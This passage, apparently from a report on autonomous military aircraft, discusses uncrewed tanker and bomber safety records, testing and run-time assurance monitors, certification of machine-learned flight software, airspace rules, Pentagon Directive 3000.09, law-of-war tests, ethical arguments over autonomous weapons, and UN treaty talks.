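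By this measure uncrewed aircraft are about two and a half times as accident-prone, but the difference in aircraft destroyed is much larger:

| Aircraft | Fiscal years | Class A mishaps | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-17, a large crewed transport | 1991–2025 | 53 | 1 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 2015–2021 | About 50 | About 32 |
| Air Mobility Command's tankers | 2022 | 0 | 0 |

The C-17 figures come from the Air Force Safety Center's *C-17 Flight Mishap History* (2026), and the Reaper's from annual averages in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. Nearly two-thirds of the Reaper's mishaps destroyed the aircraft, against one in 53 for the C-17. Many C-17 mishaps led to expensive repairs. The Mobility Forum's *AMC FY22 Mishap Statistics Scoreboard* (2022) lists three in one year: a stalled engine, an overheated engine, and jet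 blast that damaged three parked helicopters.

The C-17 fleet has lost one aircraft. The Safety Center's table leaves out flight hours, but if the fleet has flown about four million, its loss rate is 0.025 aircraft per 100,000 hours. An uncrewed transport would need to fly 12 million hours without a loss to show that it was as safe.

Figures for a single year are a poor basis for a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the Air Force's flight mishap rate reached a ten-year high in 2024, but that in 2025 the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade. The tankers' clean record in 2022 also covers only one year.

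The lack of a pilot explains only part of the Reaper's record. It has one engine, while a KC-135 has four, and one Reaper crashed in the Mediterranean because a ring wore out and the propeller came off. The U-2 is a closer comparison because it carries a pilot but also has a single engine. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 3.0 U-2s per 100,000 hours, compared with 14.2 Predators. The Predator was also newer and much cheaper, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having a pilot either.

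### Failures that nobody planned for

In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no working flight controls. They had no checklist for this failure. They steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines and reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing.

Six years later, NASA landed a similar airliner, an MD-11, using software that steered with the engines alone. Software can therefore handle even this emergency once engineers have anticipated it, but showing what software will do in unforeseen emergencies is much harder.

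Engineers can test combinations of known faults. An aircraft with 200 parts that might fail has 19,900 possible pairs of failures and about 1.3 million possible sets of three. A simulator can test all of these, but not failures of parts that engineers left off their list.

They can also limit the harm from a crash. The expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is roughly

crashes per hour × area destroyed × people per unit of area

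Suppose a tanker crash kills everyone in an area of 0.01 square kilometres. Over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, it would kill 20 people on average, and over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it would kill 0.1. Routing the tanker over the farmland instead of the suburb would therefore cut the expected deaths per crash by a factor of 200 without any change to the aircraft. However, the tanker still has to take off and land, and many air bases have towns beside them.

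### Ways to need fewer hours

Simulation is the cheapest substitute for flying. Engineers can simulate millions of flights and repeat a dangerous one until they understand it. But the results are only as good as the models of the aircraft, the weather and the sensors, so engineers can't count a simulated hour as equal to a real flight hour.

In shadow flights, the software runs aboard a crewed aircraft without controlling it, and engineers compare its commands with what the pilots did. If 100 tankers each flew 400 hours a year with such software, they would collect 300,000 hours in seven and a half years, in real weather and with real faults. The weakness is that when the software would have turned left and the pilots turned right, the rest of the flight shows little about what would have happened after a left turn.

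Giving the software control while a crew watches solves that problem, but when a pilot takes over, nobody knows whether the software would have recovered. Counting every takeover as a crash overstates the risk, and ignoring takeovers leaves out the most important evidence.

Engineers can also introduce autonomous functions in stages, perhaps starting with cruise over the ocean, then landings at quiet bases, then flights without a crew. This lets them gain experience at each stage while the consequences of failure are limited. However, even a hundred thousand hours of safe cruising would provide almost no evidence that the aircraft can land safely in a crosswind.

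Early stages of testing can be very limited. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan to test a neural network (software that learns from data) in formation flight, with two aircraft, no enemy and a reduced range of speeds and manoeuvres. The researchers would simulate every scenario beforehand, and a human pilot would fly the aircraft to and from the test range.

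### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Run-time assurance also reduces the amount of testing needed. A simple, trusted monitor checks a complex controller and takes over when the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the monitor will miss a dangerous error once in a million hours.

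Showing directly that the aircraft is safe enough would take three million hours without a failure. Testing its controller and monitor separately would take about 3,000 failure-free hours for the controller and 3,000 successful interventions by the monitor. But this saving depends heavily on the two failing independently. If both rely on the same faulty altimeter, the monitor may fail exactly when the controller does.

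American F-16s already carry a monitor of this kind. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version, which shares control with the pilot instead of suddenly taking it away. The computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It calculates the smallest safety margin h along that path and mixes the two sets of commands:

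command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−βh) while h is positive, and 1 once the margin is gone

Engineers choose β to set how late the monitor intervenes. If the margin is in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup has less than 1 percent of the control at ten seconds, 37 percent at two seconds, and all of it at zero.

In September 2024 the team tested this on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. A pilot tried to break through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and an invisible wall, and to pull more than 4 g. The aircraft did not cross the altitude limits or the wall in any of the 14 tests. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modelled ones.

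The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The engineers had not included speed among the monitor's limits, so the monitor could enforce every limit correctly while the aircraft slowed dangerously. The mathematical guarantee covers only the chosen limits and holds only if the model is accurate enough. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind.

In these flights, the monitor supervised a human pilot. The evidence is weaker for a learned controller, because *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a neural network only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A heading towards another aircraft.

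Run-time assurance also needs a safe manoeuvre that is always available. An F-16 with plenty of height can turn round, but a tanker can't turn sharply with a receiver on its boom. If a transport over the ocean doesn't have enough fuel to reach land, the monitor has no safe manoeuvre to switch to.

### Learned controllers in a real F-16

The X-62A was also the first full-sized fighter flown by learned software. It has two seats and can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022 four teams loaded their software into it and flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Those differences are a good reason not to rely on simulated hours alone.

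By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, with two pilots aboard for safety. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in all.

The final flights pitted the X-62A against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

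The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Air Force and DARPA did not say who won. An earlier program had beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

For tankers and transports, the trials' safety record matters more than who won the dogfights. The trials show that learned software can fly close to another aircraft, under strict rules, without forcing the pilots to step in. They provide almost no evidence about rare failures, because there were only 21 flights and the software kept changing between them. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every lesson from the trials "applies to every task you could give to an autonomous system". That is fair for test methods, but a dogfight lasts minutes, which is too short to test how software handles many of a transport's worst problems, such as a slow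 fuel leak, that develop over hours.

The Air Force has since moved from a one-of-a-kind aircraft to ordinary ones. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 fitted with a kit that left the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control.

### Certifying software that learned its job

Civil rules for airliners require failures that would destroy the aircraft to occur, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/N rule, showing this through testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, which is longer than anyone can test. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers built the software. Developers write down each requirement, trace the code back to it and test the code against it, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

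A neural network doesn't fit this method. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and engineers can't trace any of them to a requirement. They can still check the data, the training and the results. The FAA (the American aviation regulator) and the company Daedalean jointly flight-tested a neural network that found runways from up to five kilometres away. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reports that Daedalean's development process was compatible with the FAA's rules.

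Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing for small neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Stanford used a program called Reluplex to prove that collision-avoidance networks obeyed certain rules for every input in a given range. They also found a case in which one network broke a rule. But those networks had only a few inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. A network that processes camera images has far more, and a rule such as "recognise a damaged runway" is hard even to express mathematically.

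Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been working since 2019 on a common way to certify learned software. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only software that learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it flies. It will also exclude software more critical than level C, on a scale where level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Software with sole control of a tanker's landing would normally be level A.

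The first edition will leave out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which many air-combat agents learn. The two bodies had hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists a target of 31 December. It also lists a target of June 2027 for a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and new guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The guidance extends to reinforcement learning and to operations in which EASA expects the human user to be remote or absent. Both documents are proposals, so a manufacturer can use them to plan what evidence to gather but can't yet rely on them to get approval.

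Researchers are also attempting the hardest level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* sets out a safety argument for a level A neural network that aligns an aircraft with a runway. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

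An air force can certify its own aircraft, so it doesn't have to wait for the civil standards. It could use machine-learned software only for advice and route planning, and conventional software for landing. An aircraft carrying nuclear weapons would also have to meet separate safety standards.

### Sharing the sky

In clear weather, pilots must see and avoid other aircraft, even when air traffic controllers are guiding them, but they aren't very good at it. When two aircraft approach head-on, each at 250 knots, they close at 500 knots, so a pilot who spots a small aeroplane two nautical miles away has about 14 seconds to avoid it. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds to recognise the danger, decide and turn.

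An uncrewed aircraft needs detect-and-avoid equipment to keep clear of other aircraft. It can receive the positions that most aircraft broadcast, but it needs radar or cameras to find gliders and other aircraft that don't broadcast theirs. To give a minute's warning at 500 knots, the sensors must detect other aircraft 8.3 nautical miles away. If the aircraft has to wait 15 seconds for a distant operator to approve a turn, the sensors need another two nautical miles of range.

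The American standards body RTCA has set performance requirements for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites them in its work on certifying neural networks. Researchers have used such networks to shrink the system's very large tables of instructions. Tankers add a difficulty because their software has to let the receiving aircraft come close while still avoiding other aircraft. The operators of a stealthy bomber may not want it to use radar or broadcast its position at all.

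American rules for routine drone flights are written for much smaller aircraft. The FAA's ordinary drone rules cover aircraft under 55 pounds, and its 2025 proposal for flights beyond the operator's sight covered aircraft up to 1,320 pounds, flying no higher than 400 feet. A loaded KC-135 tanker weighs more than 300,000 pounds. Large military drones fly in airspace closed to other traffic, or elsewhere under conditional FAA authorisations. The EU puts the riskiest civil drones in a "certified" category, which requires approval for the aircraft and its operator and a licence for the remote pilot. It leaves military aircraft to national governments.

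An air force's own approval of an aircraft doesn't give it the right to fly over other countries. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international aviation, military aircraft need a country's permission to fly over its territory. They don't need permission over the high seas, but their governments must still have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

In 2013 Germany cancelled the Euro Hawk, its version of the American Global Hawk, after spending more than €500 million. It did so largely because certifying the aircraft for European airspace might have cost about as much again. The makers of the Protector, a British drone developed from the Reaper, designed it for certification from the start, and in 2025 Britain's military regulator approved it to fly over populated areas. That approval is a good precedent, although the Protector weighs less than a twentieth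 as much as a KC-135 and has a remote crew.

Emergency landings are the hardest part to arrange. A tanker crew with an engine fire can call the nearest foreign airport and land there. An uncrewed tanker might arrive with 200,000 pounds of fuel and no radio link, so its owners would need the host government's agreement before take-off. Otherwise, they would have to choose a route within reach of other runways.

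## Rules and arguments on letting machines use lethal force

An air force that could prove an uncrewed bomber flies safely would still have to decide whether the software may choose what to bomb. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main American rule is a U.S. Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. It hardly affects tankers and transports, and its effect on a bomber depends on how precisely people specify the target.

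### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous even if an operator watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for those targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon.

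The category therefore depends on who selects the target, regardless of who flies the aircraft. A crewed bomber could carry an autonomous weapon, and an uncrewed bomber would be semi-autonomous if people chose all its targets.

The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. Its directive on these weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision still does not define that phrase, as the Arms Control Association noted, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 original.

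American diplomats defended the phrase's vagueness in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. They have a point. A person would be too slow to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles, and a planner who picks a bridge as a target the day before an attack has exercised plenty of judgment without being present for the strike. But a phrase that covers both cases rules out very little, so most of the practical limits come from the review process.

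The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research in a second review, before the weapon enters service. In that review, the officials check the test results, the legal review, the training, the protection against hacking, and whether operators can understand the controls.

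The most demanding check for a long-range bomber is that the weapon must finish its attack within the period and area its commanders intended, or else stop or get instructions from an operator. A bomber that arrives three hours late with no working link can't contact an operator, so it would have to return without attacking.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
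- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would probably include many jammers.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The policy applies only to the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

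### Whether the 2023 version still applies

The January 2023 text was the first major update since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* by Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. It still appears to be in force. In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update, which suggests that they had not yet had one. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement since then. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary of defence to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, though the notice need not be public.

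Tan complains that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement matters more as other documents start to use similar terms. For example, the directive defines an "autonomous weapon system", but a contract that forbids "lethal autonomous warfare" might cover more or less than that definition.

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The order does not in itself remove the senior review, but it gives officials a reason to approve weapons quickly or to use the waiver more often. The directive that requires the review is also only a policy, so a secretary of defence could rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

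### A tanker, its escort and a bomber

Uncrewed tankers and transports are the easiest cases, because the directive excludes unarmed aircraft. If a tanker's software fired small missiles at incoming missiles to defend it, the directive would apply, but the tanker would not need the senior review as long as an operator supervised it.

An armed escort for that tanker could also skip the review in many cases. The exemption is wider if the tanker is uncrewed. A supervised weapon protecting a crewed tanker is exempt only if it is used for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, while the exemption for protecting an uncrewed tanker has neither restriction. Both exemptions cover only "materiel" (equipment) targets. An incoming missile qualifies. An enemy fighter is also equipment, but shooting it down will probably kill its pilot, and the directive does not specify how to treat that case.

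Supervising operators must also be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. An escort that kept choosing targets after losing its link to the operators would not meet this condition, so on a natural reading its designers would need the senior review.

If planners approve 12 particular buildings and let the bomber's software decide which to attack first, the bomber is semi-autonomous, because semi-autonomous software may rank selected targets. If they instead tell it to destroy any launchers of a certain type within an area, it is autonomous. The directive states that a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a "specific target group".

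| Aircraft and its orders | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed tanker or transport | Outside the directive | No |
| Escort that fires only at targets its operator selects | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised escort that selects incoming missiles itself | Autonomous but exempt | No |
| Escort that keeps selecting targets after it loses its link | Autonomous | Yes |
| Bomber that chooses among 12 approved buildings | Semi-autonomous | No |
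| Bomber sent after one battalion's launchers | Semi-autonomous, if they form a distinct group | Probably not |
| Bomber sent after any launcher of one type | Autonomous | Yes |

*How the directive would probably apply.*

The battalion is the awkward case because the bomber might avoid the senior review even though its software faces a task nearly as hard as hunting for any launcher of that type. The battalion's launchers may be parked together in a field when the bomber takes off. Eighteen hours later they may have scattered along roads full of similar trucks, and the software has to work out which vehicles still belong to the group.

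A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes must go through the review and get approval, even if its designers promise to leave the autonomous mode switched off. An uncrewed version of the B-21 that could hunt for launchers on its own would need approval even if its commanders planned to attack only bridges. Commanders also need new approval to use a weapon autonomously if it was approved as semi-autonomous.

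### The tests in the law of war

All weapons must comply with the law of war. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has never ratified the treaty but accepts its basic tests as binding custom.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Some objects, such as missile launchers, are military by nature. Others, such as bridges, become military objectives because of how the enemy uses them, and can lose that status.

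Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions requires an attacker to take practical steps such as verifying the target, choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

The Pentagon's manual on the law of war states that the law's duties fall on people, not weapons. On that view, software never has to judge whether an attack is lawful, but a commander has to be satisfied that using the weapon will be lawful, which requires predicting what it will do. That prediction becomes harder as the flight gets longer and the order vaguer.

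| Test | What people can settle before take-off | What may be left for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a named building is a military objective | Whether a vehicle is a launcher or a truck |
| Proportionality | How much civilian harm the target is worth | Whether more civilians are present, or the target matters less |
| Precautions | The weapon, the angle and the time of day | Whether to call off the attack |

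For a fixed target, the duty to call off the attack is the main thing left. Suppose that planners approve 20 targets and that each has a 0.5 percent chance per hour of ceasing to be lawful, perhaps because civilians have moved in. The chance that a target has changed after t hours is

P(changed) = 1 − 0.995^t

After two hours, the flight time of a cruise missile in the earlier example, the chance that a given target has changed is 1 percent, so on average 0.2 of the 20 targets have changed. After the bomber's 18 hours, the chance is 8.6 percent, or 1.7 targets. If the bomber's software catches four-fifths of the changes, the bomber still wrongly attacks about 0.35 targets, more than the missile would with no check. The software would have to catch about 88 percent of the changes to match the missile. If it also wrongly rejected 5 percent of the unchanged targets, it would spare nearly one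 lawful target per mission.

A short message from headquarters could do the same job much better, if it reached the bomber. Analysts on the ground may have fresh satellite pictures, intercepted messages and reports from aid agencies, none of which the bomber has.

Proportionality is harder to automate because it compares two unlike things, expected civilian harm and military advantage. Planners could give the software a ceiling, such as no attack if the estimate exceeds two civilian deaths. But suppose they accepted that figure for an attack on a bridge because an enemy column had to cross it that night. If the column crosses early, destroying the bridge brings much less advantage, and two deaths may now be excessive. The software would still allow the attack because the estimate would be within the ceiling.

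A tanker's software doesn't have to apply any of these tests, because pumping fuel isn't an attack. Airlift raises one legal complication, because the Geneva Conventions require medical aircraft to obey every summons to land. To claim protection as a medical aircraft, an uncrewed Caravan used only to carry casualties would need a way to receive and obey such a summons, even after losing contact with its operators.

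### Whether software might behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. He also argued that it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and may combine information from several sensors faster than a person can.

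Arkin argued that a machine could make mistakes and still behave better than real soldiers do. He cited a 2006 U.S. Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. He also supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers had shown that they behaved better than soldiers.

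Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" would check each attack against coded rules and block any that broke them. It resembles the run-time assurance monitors on fighters, with the advantage that holding fire is nearly always available as a safe fallback. But it would have to determine whether somebody is a civilian, which no instrument can measure in the way an F-16's computer measures height. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, has argued for years that this takes an understanding of context and intentions that machines lack. Recent AI systems interpret pictures far better than those Sharkey first criticised, which weakens his argument in general, but a bomber's view of a truck from high altitude may not contain enough information to show whether the people inside are civilians.

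Arkin's argument is weaker for strategic strike than for infantry. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a family car, but bomber crews mostly attack places that other people have chosen. On 7 May 1999 a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit the coordinates that planners had supplied. The planners had intended to strike a Yugoslav arms agency, but they placed it wrongly on the map and then checked the location against databases that did not show the embassy's current address. A calmer crew would not have prevented the attack, and an ethical governor using the same databases would probably have allowed it.

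The willingness to take risks could matter more. An uncrewed bomber could fly past a target a second time to check it without endangering a crew. But commanders might be reluctant to risk a $700 million aircraft on a second pass, so the benefit would be greater with a cheaper one.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombing a column of soldiers who had clearly tried to surrender. He asked who would be responsible for the crime.

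Sparrow concluded that using weapons that choose their own targets is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can fairly be blamed for what the weapons do, and nobody could be. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned that the machine might do unexpected things. The commander did not choose the target and may have had no way to predict the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer.

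One reply is that the commander chose to use a weapon whose behaviour was hard to predict, and should answer for that choice. This reply is stronger when the danger was obvious than when the weapon had passed every test and the commander had good reason to trust it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared such weapons to other engineered products in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Society accepts that a well-built bridge has a small chance of collapse, and holds people responsible for setting and meeting a tolerable level of risk. If they have done so, an accident that still happens may be nobody's fault.

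Governments can also pay for harm without convicting anyone. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the US government paid $4.5 million to the victims' families and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. Many people thought this was inadequate, and the case shows that light or absent punishment is already a problem when people make all the decisions.

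For strategic strike, the size of the responsibility gap depends on the order people gave. If they chose a specific building, investigators can ask who chose it and why, as they did after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If the order was only to look for launchers, investigators may find just that a neural network misclassified a fuel truck as a launcher. A supervisor's quick approval would not necessarily close the gap, because people tend to trust automated recommendations too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

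The argument about lethal force barely applies to refuelling or airlift. An autonomous tanker that tears off a receiver's probe may kill someone, and investigators may struggle to explain why the software did it. But that would be an accident, like the KC-46's broken booms, and air forces, manufacturers and courts already have ways to deal with accidents.

### Dignity and predictability

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the area, duration and scale of use. It also said they should attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present, while a person supervises and can step in.

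A bomber hunting for missile launchers in an empty desert could meet most of these conditions, though it would have to stop attacking when it lost its communications link. It could not meet them over a city. Nor could it meet them if it chose which bridges to attack, because a bridge is a military objective only through its use or location.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that apply force without a person choosing the specific target, which excludes a cruise missile aimed at a named building. The predictability argument therefore supports a limit that armed forces could accept in much of strategic strike. That limit would constrain attacks on mobile targets, for which planners most want autonomy.

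A separate objection, based on dignity, would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, argued in a 2013 report to the UN that machines, which can't understand what it means to kill, should not be given the power of life and death over people. Campaigners often add that software reduces its victims to data. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the two organisations repeated their call for rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

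The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that it is hard to see why death by an autonomous weapon violates dignity more than death by an ordinary bomb. His reply is persuasive for a strike on a building, because neither the crew of a B-2 nor the planners who launch a cruise missile see the people inside. The dignity objection is more convincing when software picks out a person. In 2014 American planners listed enemy leaders among the targets for long-range weapons. A bomber that decided which passenger in a convoy was the leader would be doing what Heyns objected to.

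### The case from speed and lost links

Military arguments for autonomous weapons usually begin with speed. Suppose an enemy fires eight missiles at a tanker, and the tanker's escort detects them 40 kilometres away. At 1,000 metres per second, they arrive in 40 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at only four of them. The directive's exemptions for defensive weapons reflect this problem, and even many supporters of a treaty accept automatic defences against missiles.

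Speed matters much less when the target is a bridge, since people have hours to choose it. It matters for a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but even then, waiting a few seconds for a person's approval would be harmless if the communications link worked.

The risk of losing the communications link is therefore the better argument for an autonomous bomber. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman predicted that jamming and the pace of combat would push armed forces towards autonomy in small steps, and that a ban would fail because each step would look reasonable. They preferred to develop standards from existing law.

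At first, a person could approve every weapon release. The bomber could then be allowed to attack named targets without a communications link, then named groups of targets, and finally any launcher in an area. The first two changes give the software very little discretion, but the last gives it the most just when its commanders know least about what its sensors detect. Commanders could avoid this by letting the bomber attack mobile launchers only when it has a link or a crewed aircraft is nearby, and sending it home otherwise. Some launchers would then escape, and how much that matters depends on what they can do.

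Autonomy helps tankers and transports operate under jamming without raising the question of whether machines should be allowed to use lethal force. If an uncrewed tanker loses its link and its software extends its wait by 20 minutes, it may waste fuel, but the software hasn't selected a person to attack.

### Faster escalation and easier wars

Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which two sides' weapons could react to each other faster than anyone could stop them, much as trading software has caused sudden crashes in stock markets. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game is weak evidence about how real governments would behave, but it shows that such escalation is plausible.

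An armed escort seems more likely than a bomber to start such a sequence, because it may meet enemy aircraft at close range in a crisis and have only seconds to decide whether they are attacking. A bomber takes hours to arrive, which gives leaders time to reconsider and recall it, provided the order can reach it.

A related worry is that governments will use force more readily if none of their own people can die. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Players were more willing to send uncrewed aircraft on missions than crewed ones, which supports the worry, but they also responded more mildly when an enemy shot an uncrewed one down. Similarly, after Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike when he heard that it might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate for an uncrewed aircraft.

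That restraint concerned a surveillance aircraft that had harmed nobody. A bomber kills as many people without a crew as with one, so the country it bombs has just as much reason to retaliate. For strategic strike, the easier decision to attack probably matters more than the milder reaction to losing an aircraft.

This is also the only argument that applies to refuelling and airlift. A government that can keep bombers and troops supplied without risking tanker and transport crews may find a distant war easier to start or continue. The effect is indirect, and it would be hard to base a rule about tankers on it, because the same aircraft also make relief flights possible.

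### Twelve years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. The UN General Assembly can't make binding rules on weapons, but it decides by majority, so its votes better reflect governments' opinions.

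| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | In favour |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | In favour |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

*Votes on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.*

The resolutions called for reports and consultations, and a state could vote for one without supporting a treaty. Russia opposed all three. The change in the American vote mattered more than the small drop in the total, because the two largest nuclear powers were now voting the same way.

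The convention's expert group has worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, revises after each round. The May 2025 version described an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Under its two-tier approach, states would not use weapons that can't comply with the law of war, and would keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others, for example by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation. An autonomous bomber sent after launchers would most likely fall in the second tier.

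In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the obvious occasion to start them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate an international instrument", but put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Both reactions are understandable,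 because the group may now write an instrument but the states that don't want a binding one have conceded nothing yet.

The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and has also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument, although Jurist describes some of them as only open to negotiating one.

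China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its working papers define an unacceptable weapon as one that cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A bomber that humans could recall would fall outside this definition even if it chose its own targets.

Treaty supporters could leave the consensus forum and write their own agreement, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many countries, including, to some extent, those that did not join. But only the United States, Russia and China operate long-range bombers. If all three stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind any of the air forces most likely to build an uncrewed bomber.

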